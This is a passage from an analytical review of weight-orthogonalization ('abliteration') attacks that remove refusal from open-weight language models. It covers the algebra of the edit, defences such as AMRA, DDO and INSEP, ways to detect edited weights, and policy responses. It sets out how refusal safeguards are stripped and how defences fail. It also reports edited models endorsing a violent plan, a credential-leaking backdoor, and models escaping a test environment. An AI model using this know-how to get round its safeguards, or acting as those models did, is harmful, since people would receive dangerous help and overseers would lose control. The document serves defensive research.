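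It is less clear that the *length* of the refusals made the difference. The comparison models had no extra safety training, so thousands of additional refusals of any length might have helped. Fine-tuning a model on the same prompts with one-line refusals would have settled this. The scoring may also overstate the method's benefit. The judge sorted replies into safe and unsafe, so a protected model that gave the neutral overview but never refused could still have scored as if it had.

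### Aliases and decoys

Truong's method, AMRA, attacks the estimate. It edits the writing matrices so that they stop writing along the refusal direction and write the same signal along a random vector a, called an alias. With a single direction, the new matrix is

W − r rᵀW + a rᵀW.

The first two terms are weight orthogonalization itself. The developer removes r before an attacker can, and the third term keeps the information by moving it elsewhere. Later matrices that read the stream then need corrections, so that they respond to the alias roughly as they once responded to r. (Truong finds the directions with a principal component analysis of the activations, and used one for Llama 3 8B and four for Gemma 2 9B.)

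On Gemma 2 9B, the edit lowered the refusal score from 7.12 to −16.01 without the defence and from 7.20 to −1.31 with it. If the score is the log-odds that Arditi and colleagues used, −1.31 corresponds to a refusal probability of about 21%, so the defence weakened the edit but did not stop it. The defence also cut accuracy on GSM8K from 56.2% to 33.6%. On Llama 3 8B, it did little harm but also helped little. AMRA raised the score after the edit from 5.69 to 7.85, but on the same scale 5.69 is already a refusal probability above 99%. Because the edit barely worked on the unprotected model, this result is weak evidence for the defence. Truong tested no other attack and names this as the main limitation.

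Muhamed and colleagues leave the refusal signal in place and hide it behind a larger one. Their method, DDO, takes over a few MLP neurons that contribute little to the stream. Each one reads a, the component of its input along r, and writes an amount proportional to

β a² σ(βa)

along a decoy direction perpendicular to r. Here β is a positive constant and σ is a smooth switch between 0 and 1, so the output is close to zero when a is strongly negative and grows with the square of a when it is positive. Harmful prompts therefore produce a much larger decoy than harmless ones, and difference-in-means picks up the decoy.

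Suppose the average harmful activation differs from the average harmless one by 5r, and the decoy adds 20u, where r and u are perpendicular unit vectors. The measured difference is then 5r + 20u, which has a length of about 20.6 and a cosine similarity with r of 0.24. Removing that direction from a vector that lies entirely along r would take away only 6% of its squared length. Muhamed and colleagues prove more generally that a strong enough decoy keeps the estimated direction nearly perpendicular to the true one.

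That does not quite show that refusal survives. Projecting the estimated direction out of 5r + 20u leaves nothing, so at that layer the harmful and harmless averages become equal, along r as well as along u. This is true of any difference in means, with or without a decoy. Refusal can survive only through what the averages leave out, such as variation between prompts or between layers. (The example and the objection follow from the algebra and do not come from the paper.)

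The experiments also suggest that DDO has more in common with ReFAT than the word "decoy" implies, because much of its protection comes from optimising against a simulated attack. Decoys in random perpendicular directions lowered the success rate of ablation on Llama 3 8B only from 85.1% to 72.3%. Decoys optimised for four goals lowered it to 1.8%. One of those goals was that a simulated attack should change the model's output as little as possible, and without it the success rate was 43.2%.

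DDO takes about two minutes on one graphics card for each setting tried, and it leaves the rest of the weights unchanged. In the main test, ablation succeeded on fewer than 10% of requests in all six model families. On Llama 3 8B, the weight-editing tool that had defeated ReFAT succeeded on 18%. The model still answered 91.6% of the harmless prompts that look harmful, down from 94.8% before DDO. But when the attacker kept adapting to the protected model, the attack succeeded on up to 65% of requests, compared with 58% against RepBend, the best of the trained defences in that test.

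If the decoys' total strength is fixed, adding more makes each one weaker. Spreading a total strength B evenly over k directions leaves each with B/√k, so four directions are each half as strong as one would be. In the researchers' tests, going from one group of decoys to four gave better protection against edits that remove many directions, but raised the success rate of single-direction ablation from 10% to 27%. A developer choosing the number of decoys therefore has to guess which attack to prepare for.

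### How INSEP removes the signal

Brugere and colleagues try to prevent an attacker from estimating the refusal direction r. Their method, INSEP, fine-tunes a model until its activations for harmful and harmless prompts overlap along r, while other parts of the training keep its behaviour the same.

They measure the overlap with a separability score. For each prompt, take the activation's component along r at the last token. Then

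d = (mean on harmful prompts − mean on harmless prompts)² / (variance on harmful prompts + variance on harmless prompts).

In the earlier two-number example, the components along r averaged 6.4 for harmful prompts and 1.4 for harmless ones. If both groups have a variance of 1, then d = 25 / 2 = 12.5. Suppose training moves the averages to 4.2 and 3.8 and raises both variances to 4. Then d = 0.16 / 8 = 0.02, and a prompt's component along r is almost useless for telling whether the prompt is harmful. Multiplying every activation by a constant leaves d unchanged, so the model can't lower d just by shrinking its activations.

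Training recomputes r from every new batch of prompts, as an attacker would after each change to the weights. It measures d at every layer and by default works on the layer where d is largest. From 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, it also picks the 64 of each that are easiest to tell apart along a chosen axis, because a good average could hide a group of prompts that still stand out. This search is quick, even though there are about 10³⁷ ways to choose 64 prompts from 128. Once the prompts are sorted along the axis, the best subset is always an unbroken run, which leaves 65 candidates per group and 65 × 65 = 4,225 pairs to compare.

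Minimizing d alone could produce a model that cannot tell harmful requests from harmless ones, since such a model has a d of zero. Three more terms in the loss prevent this. The first preserves the original model's refusals of harmful prompts, and the second preserves its answers to harmless ones. Both leave out the original model's mistakes. The third trains the model to refuse even when its reply already begins with words of agreement. Training takes 150 steps and changes only a low-rank correction to the attention and MLP output matrices, the same matrices the attacker edits.

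In Llama 3.2 1B, the training removed the separation between harmful and harmless prompts along r, as intended. Before this training, a random harmful prompt lay further along r than a random harmless one 99.7% of the time. Afterwards, it did so 48.8% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

A linear classifier that also takes into account how much activations vary in each direction could still separate the two kinds of prompt 99.9% of the time. Such a classifier can use a tiny gap between the two groups if the prompts hardly vary along it, while difference-in-means depends on a large gap. Removing the classifier's direction did not remove refusal either. The average StrongREJECT score, which measures harm, was 0.036, about the same as the 0.032 after the usual edit. This direction already separates the prompts at the first layer of the untrained model, so it probably reflects what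 a prompt is about. The researchers have not identified what now carries the decision to refuse.

The separability term accounts for only part of the protection. On Qwen2.5 7B, the usual edit produced harm of 0.80 in the unprotected model and 0.05 after full INSEP training. With the separability term switched off and the prompts chosen at random, the edit produced harm of 0.43. The terms that only preserve behaviour, including the training on replies that begin with agreement, therefore accounted for about half of the reduction in harm from this attack.

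### When a low harm score means a broken model

A harm score measures how much a reply helps with a harmful request. A model that writes gibberish, changes the subject or refuses everything gets an excellent score, and training against an attack can easily produce such a model.

Both large comparisons include defences that blocked the attack but damaged the model. When Muhamed and colleagues applied a general safety method called latent adversarial training to Yi 1.5 9B, ablation succeeded on 0% of harmful requests. But the model answered only 0.4% of harmless prompts that look harmful, and its conversation score on MT-Bench fell from 7.92 to 1.00. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, stayed at 71.3, so a developer who checked only MMLU and harmful requests would have missed the damage.

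Brugere and colleagues therefore combine harm with other measures:

score = (1 − harm) × (lowest of coherence, directness and 1 − over-refusal) × (share of the original MMLU score kept, at most 1).

Directness is the share of replies that try to answer the question, and over-refusal is the share of harmless but harmful-looking prompts that the model refuses. Taking the lowest of the three prevents a model from offsetting incoherent replies with a high score on another measure. In their version of AMRA on Gemma 2 2B, harm averaged 0.007, compared with 0.060 for INSEP. But only 17% of the replies were direct, and the model kept 49% of its MMLU score, so its overall score was 0.993 × 0.17 × 0.49 ≈ 0.08, compared with 0.85 for INSEP.

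The minimum is deliberately harsh, and the product has no natural unit. A developer who cares more about safety than helpfulness might weight the measures differently, so the separate measures are more informative than the ranking.

### Seven defences, five attacks, eight models

Brugere and colleagues applied seven defences to eight chat models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, from the Llama, OLMo, Gemma, Mistral, Qwen and Phi families. Besides INSEP, ReFAT, ART and AMRA, they tested three methods that other groups had designed for other threats. Representation rerouting disrupts the activations that lead to harmful replies. Latent adversarial training teaches a model to behave well while its activations are under attack. Booster is meant to limit the damage from harmful fine-tuning.

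Four of the five attacks edit the weights: the usual edit, the affine version, one that removes several directions, and an automated search. The fifth puts words of agreement at the start of the model's reply. The researchers trained every defence with three random seeds and ran the first three attacks three times on each trained model, which gave 33 harm measurements for each combination of defence and model.

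The figures in the table are averages over the eight models, except in the last column, which gives the lowest coherence, directness or willingness to answer on any model. The AMRA figures exclude Phi-4 because the method did not fit its architecture.

| Defence | Harm | Score, average attack | Score, worst attack | Lowest quality on any model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
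| Representation rerouting | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| ART | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Latent adversarial training | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Booster | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| None | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.90 |
| ReFAT | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.93 |
| AMRA | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

INSEP had the highest score on every model when the researchers averaged over attacks, and on seven of the eight when they used only the most effective attack. It still leads without the agreement attack, which it specifically trains against and the others mostly do not. When the attacker can choose the most effective attack, INSEP's score falls by 7%, while that of latent adversarial training falls by 58%.

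Models protected with INSEP refused an average of 10.5% of the harmless prompts that look harmful, up from 6.1%, and Phi-4's refusals rose from 10.3% to 21.7%. (The averages here are calculated from the published results for each model.) MMLU scores stayed level or rose slightly on four models but fell by 3.3 to 3.8 points on the other four, including all three with 13 or 14 billion parameters. If the loss grows with model size, it could matter for the far larger models that developers now release. The defence was also much weaker on Mistral 7B, with average harm of 0.29.

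The comparison probably exaggerates INSEP's lead. The researchers had to rebuild ReFAT, ART and AMRA from their papers, because no code was public, and ran the competing methods largely at their default settings. ReFAT did worse than no defence on five models, which may reflect either the method itself or flaws in the rebuilt version. When five of the methods got an equal search for better settings on Qwen2.5 7B, representation rerouting rose from 0.46 to 0.76 and AMRA from 0.42 to 0.74. INSEP's best version still led with 0.95, but by a smaller margin. Nobody has compared DDO, extended refusal or DeepRefusal with INSEP directly.

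The attacks also used largely the same prompt collections as INSEP's training. When the researchers used prompts from a separate collection on Llama 3.2 1B, harm was only 0.033, which is reassuring for one small model. A wider search for the refusal direction raised worst-case harm on the same model to 0.33, compared with 0.80 for the unprotected version. Training INSEP against a wider range of estimates reduced this to 0.13 but took more than three times as many steps. Brugere and colleagues did not test an attacker who optimises a new direction on the protected model. They describe INSEP as a way to make attacks that depend on estimating a direction harder, and do not claim that it would stop every attacker.

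### Defences against fine-tuning

Defences against tampering have mostly been designed to stop fine-tuning attacks, and so far they have given little protection against the edit. Young reports that on Llama 3.1 8B, a strong version of the edit succeeded 79% to 98% of the time against these defences, compared with 99% without any defence. In the INSEP grid, Booster lowered average harm from 0.50 to 0.38. Against the automated search, the strongest attack on most of the models, it reduced harm only from 0.82 to 0.65. Booster also left Mistral 7B producing coherent text only 10% of the time.

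This is not very surprising, because defences against fine-tuning are designed to make gradient steps on harmful examples less effective, and the edit doesn't use gradient steps.

Protection against the edit does not carry over to fine-tuning either. Brugere and colleagues fine-tuned all seven protected versions of Llama 3.2 1B on harmful examples for 100 steps. Harm reached 0.73 in the unprotected model and 0.72 in the INSEP model. Four of the other protected models ended up slightly more harmful than the unprotected one. Leaving fine-tuning out of the grid is reasonable when comparing defences against the edit, but an attacker can choose either method. A defence that stops only the edit mainly protects against people who would use an automatic editing tool and try nothing else.

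According to Young, another approach, decoy hardening, lets the edit remove refusal but makes the model answer most hazardous requests with false information. This is meant to make the answers less useful to an attacker, so it could in principle help against other attacks too. However, a model trained to give convincing wrong answers would cause problems if it ever gave them to an honest user.

### What a convincing test would include

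A test should first show that the attack works on the unprotected model. Truong's Llama 3 result carries little weight because it lacks this check. The attacker should know which defence the developer used, re-estimate the refusal direction on the protected model from independent prompts, and be able to try several different methods. The test should report the worst result for the defence, since a real attacker keeps the edit that works. Young cites evidence that small changes to an attack can overturn a claim that a safeguard is durable, and ReFAT's results on Llama 3 8B show how large the reversal can be.

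Results for latent adversarial training and AMRA varied so much between seeds that a single run could have made either look good or useless. On Qwen2.5 7B, AMRA's average score of 0.42 had a standard error of 0.20.

The quality checks need to cover written answers to ordinary questions and to harmless questions that sound harmful, both before and after the attack. A control model should be trained on the same extra safety data, without the part of the method specific to the defence. INSEP's tests come closest to meeting these requirements. Extended refusal still lacks this control.

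The test should also include fine-tuning, alone and combined with the edit, even if every current defence fails that part. Someone other than the designers should run the whole test on models much larger than 14 billion parameters, where removing refusal would do more harm.

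## How permanent is the edit, and what follows for open-weight releases?

Weight orthogonalization is permanent because it changes the saved model. Every copy of the edited file has the same direction removed from its matrices, so no further step is needed when the model runs. But anyone who has the original file can go back to it, and further training can teach the edited model to refuse again.

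### What the edit throws away

To reverse the edit W′ = W − r rᵀW, we would have to add r rᵀW back. The edited matrices still reveal r, as the next part shows, but they no longer contain the row vector rᵀW. Many different originals lead to the same edited matrix. For any row vector c,

(W + r c) − r rᵀ(W + r c) = W − r rᵀW,

because rᵀr = 1. In the earlier worked example, the edit turned the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 1) into one with rows (−0.8, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.6). It would have turned the matrix with rows (−0.2, 0.8) and (1.4, −0.6) into exactly the same thing. Someone who has only the result can't tell which of the two it came from.

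The edit removes one number from each column of each writing matrix. For Llama 3 70B, that is only about 3.1 million numbers, or 6 megabytes at two bytes each. Someone who saved them along with r before the edit could later restore the model, apart from rounding, but it is simpler to keep or download the original.

Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, stresses in *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) that nobody can recall an open-weight model after publication. The same is true of edited copies, which would remain in circulation even if the developer withdrew the original.

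Retraining could restore refusal in two ways. Gradient steps can give the writing matrices a component along r again, and the matrices that read from the residual stream may still respond to it, because the edit never changed them. The model could also learn to refuse using another direction. The defence ReFAT is indirect evidence for this, because it trains a model to refuse while r is ablated, which is much the same condition as in an edited model. Either way, the model would have learned new refusal behaviour rather than recovered the developer's original version, and someone could edit the model again.

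### The trace an exact edit leaves

An exact edit leaves one direction along which none of the edited matrices can write. We can look for that direction without knowing r. (This test and the estimates below follow from the algebra and do not come from a source.)

For every writing matrix, multiply W by its own transpose, and add up the results:

S = Σ W Wᵀ.

For a unit vector u, uᵀSu is the sum of the squared components of all the matrices' columns along u, so it measures how strongly the model's weights can write in that direction. Its minimum is the smallest eigenvalue of S, and the matching eigenvector is the direction where that minimum occurs. After an exact edit, the smallest eigenvalue is zero and its eigenvector is r (or −r, which is equivalent).

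With the single matrix of the worked example, S has rows (5, 5) and (5, 10) before the edit, and its eigenvalues are about 13.1 and 1.9. After the edit, S has rows (1.28, −0.96) and (−0.96, 0.72), and its eigenvalues are 2 and 0. The eigenvector for 0 is (0.6, 0.8), the direction the edit removed.

In Llama 3 70B, 161 matrices with about 3.1 million columns write to a residual stream of 8,192 dimensions. All those columns are very unlikely to be perpendicular to the same direction by chance. Computing S takes about as much arithmetic as running the model on 3,000 tokens, and requires no prompts or copy of the original model. But training may leave some directions little used, so a very small eigenvalue of S would be stronger evidence of the edit if unedited models of the same family had none that small.

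Several things blur the trace:

- Rounding leaves a remainder along r. At 16 bits this should be a few thousandths of what an ordinary direction receives, which is still easy to spot. At four bits it could be around a tenth.
- A partial-strength edit leaves some of each matrix's component along r, so the eigenvalue is no longer zero.
- If each layer loses a different direction, no single direction is missing from all of them. Someone would have to examine the matrices one by one.
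- Restoring the rows to their original lengths moves the missing direction. If D is the diagonal matrix of rescaling factors, the new matrix DW′ can't write along D⁻¹r, and D differs from matrix to matrix.
- Later fine-tuning, or averaging the weights with those of another model, can restore part of the component.

The leak in post-norm models doesn't obscure the trace, because it arises after the writing matrix. The edits found by search in Young's 2026 study vary in strength with depth and leave the embedding unchanged, so this test would detect them less reliably than it would detect the 2024 version. ARA doesn't project out a direction, so it may not leave a zero.

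A missing direction also doesn't prove that someone removed refusal. AMRA, the defence that moves the refusal signal to a random alias a, begins by removing r from the writing matrices. Its new matrices write only (rᵀa) rᵀW along r, and rᵀa is typically about 0.016 in size for two random directions in 4,000 dimensions. A model protected against the edit could therefore look almost exactly like an edited one, and we would have to see how it responds to requests to tell which it is.

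A copy of the original model makes the edit much easier to identify. Subtracting an edited matrix from the original gives a multiple of r rᵀW, which has rank one even if the edit was applied at partial strength. If the columns of all these differences are multiples of the same vector, projection is a much better explanation than ordinary fine-tuning.

Checking only whether a file has changed doesn't require this algebra. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes a joint paper in which Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to check a cryptographic signature before they test a model's behaviour. A valid signature shows that the file matches the one its developer published. Behavioural tests can't show this, because an altered model may behave normally on every test.

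People who deliberately download an edited model have to trust whoever made it. The security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that made the model leak a project's credentials when it encountered a trigger. The developer's signature on the original model wouldn't help users check an edited copy, because the copy is supposed to differ from the original.

### How many edited models are in circulation?

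Hugging Face, a website for sharing open-weight models, listed about 600 abliterated models in 2024 and over 6,000 in May 2026, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a report by the US broadcaster NPR. They outnumbered models that had lost their safeguards in other ways, according to NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre in Nebraska supported by the US Department of Homeland Security, which NPR cited. In September, NCITE (2026) gave a lower figure of "more than 5,000", perhaps because it used older data or a narrower definition.

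These figures count listings, not users. The same edit can appear several times in different file formats, and a model that nobody downloads counts as much as a popular one. The tenfold rise is good evidence that editing and sharing models has become easier, which fits the spread of automated tools that NPR describes, but it is much weaker evidence of how often people use the edited models.

Larger models are harder to run at home. At two bytes per weight, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters takes up 5.6 terabytes, far more than a personal computer can hold in memory. A hosted service removes this obstacle. In September 2026, Abliteration, a Palo Alto startup, began selling access to an edited version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released the month before. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* reports that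 the startup used orthogonalization and that it claims the model's reasoning and coding abilities "carry over unchanged". Earlier studies suggest that losses in ability could be small, but they also found some large ones, so benchmark results for this model are needed to support the claim.

The startup told Gizmodo that its models still won't write text describing child sexual abuse material or self-harm. Removing one general refusal direction would normally affect refusals on these subjects too, so the company probably enforces these limits by other means, such as a filter. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, says customers can set up their own moderation but the company has not yet introduced robust identity checks. A hosting company has the same controls as a closed model's developer, but it decides whether to use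 them.

### What people use them for

Supporters of edited models mainly cite security work. A company testing its defences may need a model to write a convincing phishing email or attack a test network, and an ordinary chat model may refuse. The startup's co-founder told TechCrunch that defenders should be able to "move as fast as possible" in modelling attackers. According to SC Media, some security firms find edited models valuable for this work, while others prefer to fine-tune existing models. Samuel Hunter of NCITE told NPR that police could use a modified model to simulate possible terrorist attacks.

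Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops an automated abliteration tool, told NPR that a very small group of companies decides what is acceptable, and that reserving unrestricted models for the powerful would entrench their power. He compares a language model to a search engine, which criminals can also use.

The evidence of misuse is mostly anecdotal. NPR cites a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives, and a cybercrime forum user who recommended an abliteration tool to someone who wanted to make scam calls. Hadley's organisation has recorded more than 30 plots or attacks in which AI gave operational help, with over 70 deaths. That count covers AI tools in general, so we can't tell from it how many of the attackers used a model without refusal, or whether they would have failed without AI.

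Hadley also reports a pilot test of 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, that covered nearly 2,500 terrorism-related responses. Two models that other people had stripped of their safeguards complied with 89% and 100% of requests. The models as a whole fully refused only 57% of the time, and compliance rose from 17% to 42% when the same request came with a research purpose instead of a harmful one. For some requests, then, users could have gotten an answer by lying about their purpose, and the edit would have added little except convenience.

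Hunter worries more about encouragement than information. Some edited models respond to a plan for violence with cheerful approval, which could matter to an isolated person with nobody to talk them out of it. When NCITE demonstrated such models at the US Congress in September, a staff member asked for a plan for an attack, then asked whether to carry it out, and the model answered yes. The demonstration shows how completely an edit can remove refusal, but not whether the plan would have worked.

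### Removing knowledge before release

If refusal can't reliably protect an open-weight model, the developer can try to limit the dangerous knowledge the model learns. NPR reports early research in which filtering material about biological weapons out of the training data reduced how often models gave harmful information. The edit can't undo this protection, whichever direction r it removes, because it can't restore what the model never learned.

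Some Chinese developers have started to reduce dangerous abilities before release, though not necessarily by filtering. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent cut back the offensive cyber functions of its Hy4 model in November 2026, and that Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. How well these reductions survive editing depends on whether the companies left the skills out of training or only trained the models to refuse.

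The main objection to filtering is that dangerous and useful knowledge overlap. Hadley points out that a model able to reason like a chemist with a doctorate will understand explosives. Finding a security flaw is a large part of both fixing it and exploiting it, so a filter strict enough to prevent attacks could also make the model worse at defence. Users can also supply some of the filtered-out knowledge by putting documents in the prompt or fine-tuning the model on them. Filtering therefore seems best suited to narrow fields where the dangerous material is rare and specialised, and least suited to programming.

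### Testing the model without its refusal

A developer can also remove refusal from its own model before release and measure what the model can then do. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* was built for this purpose. In its tests of Llama 3 models, checking only the unedited versions would have missed most of the danger found in the larger models.

Hadley wants developers of the most capable open-weight models to try removing refusal from them and publish the results. If removal succeeds and the model is highly capable, he thinks a controlled release or no release may be the right response. He says he knows of no major open-weight release whose developer published such a test. OpenAI came close in August 2025, when it fine-tuned its gpt-oss models to perform as well as possible on dangerous biology and hacking tasks and published the findings alongside the weights.

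A failed attempt to remove refusal is little reassurance, because another method may succeed, as ARA did on Gemma-4-31B where the plain edit had failed. The TamperBench researchers say current defences don't appear strong enough to guarantee a released model's safety (University of Waterloo, *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*). It is safer to assume that someone will remove refusal and to base the release decision on the model's abilities.

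The harder objection is that the test happens once, while the weights stay available permanently. People will later combine the model with better tools, more data or better prompting, and the developer can't withdraw it if the test underestimated the risk. Testing also helps only if a bad result can stop or delay the release.

### Controls at hosting providers

The relevant hosts are websites such as Hugging Face, which distribute files, and inference providers, which run models on their own hardware for customers. NPR notes that the *International AI Safety Report* mentions limits on access to models trained specifically for harmful purposes. Hadley thinks inference providers are especially well placed to check customers who run models stripped of refusal at scale.

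A website could scan new uploads for the trace described above. The scan would catch exact edits with misleading labels, but most of the blurred versions would need closer inspection, and a determined uploader could hide the trace. The scan would also flag legitimate research, and removing every edited model would make it harder for outsiders to study published edits as Young did.

Taking an edited model down from one website won't stop people from sharing copies elsewhere, and Weidmann told NPR that he is working to keep his tool available if platforms remove edited models. Controls on inference providers are more likely to work for the largest models, because few people can run those themselves. But Hadley expects that a provider could still operate from a country with permissive rules and accept customers from anywhere.

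### Staged or withheld release

A developer can first offer a model through its own servers and publish the weights later, or not at all. Moonshot began serving Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and released the weights on 27 July. In between, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an assessment. According to Hadley, the model completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American systems, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits. The delay gave outsiders time to evaluate the model, but the assessment came out only four days before the weights.

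Alibaba went further in November, when it launched its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. Ding and Anderson link both this decision and the cuts in cyber ability to a Chinese government proposal to ban exports of AI tools that could be used to attack critical infrastructure or government networks.

Withholding a model helps only until someone else publishes an equally capable one. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, cites a July estimate by the AI Security Institute that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber ability. Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, and Hedlin argues that the United States should develop safer ones or it will leave their development to China. Alibaba's decision to withhold a model weakens the assumption that Chinese companies will always publish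 theirs, though it is one company and one model.

Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute Europe told Tom's Hardware, in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, that many safety concerns are sincere, but that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic also have a commercial interest in restricting open-weight models, because these cheaper models threaten their business. That conflict of interest is a good reason to have someone independent judge the risk, but it doesn't show that the risk is small.

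The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes giving American companies an antitrust exemption so that they can cooperate on security. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. The institute concedes that the range of models strong enough to compete and safe enough to publish may be narrow. If the evaluators tested each model with its refusals intact, they would probably overestimate that range.

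### What United States lawmakers proposed in 2026

Members of Congress learned about edited models mainly through demonstrations. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *ICYMI—Politico* (2026) reports that NCITE let House members try some behind closed doors in April. The committee's chairman asked one model how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds.

The proposals from that spring mostly concerned assessment and the largest developers. In March, according to the newsletter Control Plane, Representative August Pfluger asked the Government Accountability Office to study how extremists could use generative AI. A bill of his that had passed committee the previous autumn would require the Department of Homeland Security to assess such threats every year.

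In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would override state laws on AI model development for three years, as Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, hire licensed auditors and report serious incidents. CAISI would write voluntary standards on subjects that include model tampering, according to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. The summary lists no duty specific to open-weight releases and no requirement to test a model with refusal removed, but an auditor could still ask for such a test when judging whether a developer's plan is adequate.

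An executive order of 2 June called for a voluntary review of new models before release. Gizmodo reports that the framework the administration introduced in August exempts all open-source models, whose safeguards are the easiest for users to remove.

In July, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most advanced systems to remain able to slow down, suspend or shut down their models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). For open-weight models, such a rule would either have little effect after release or amount to a ban on their release.
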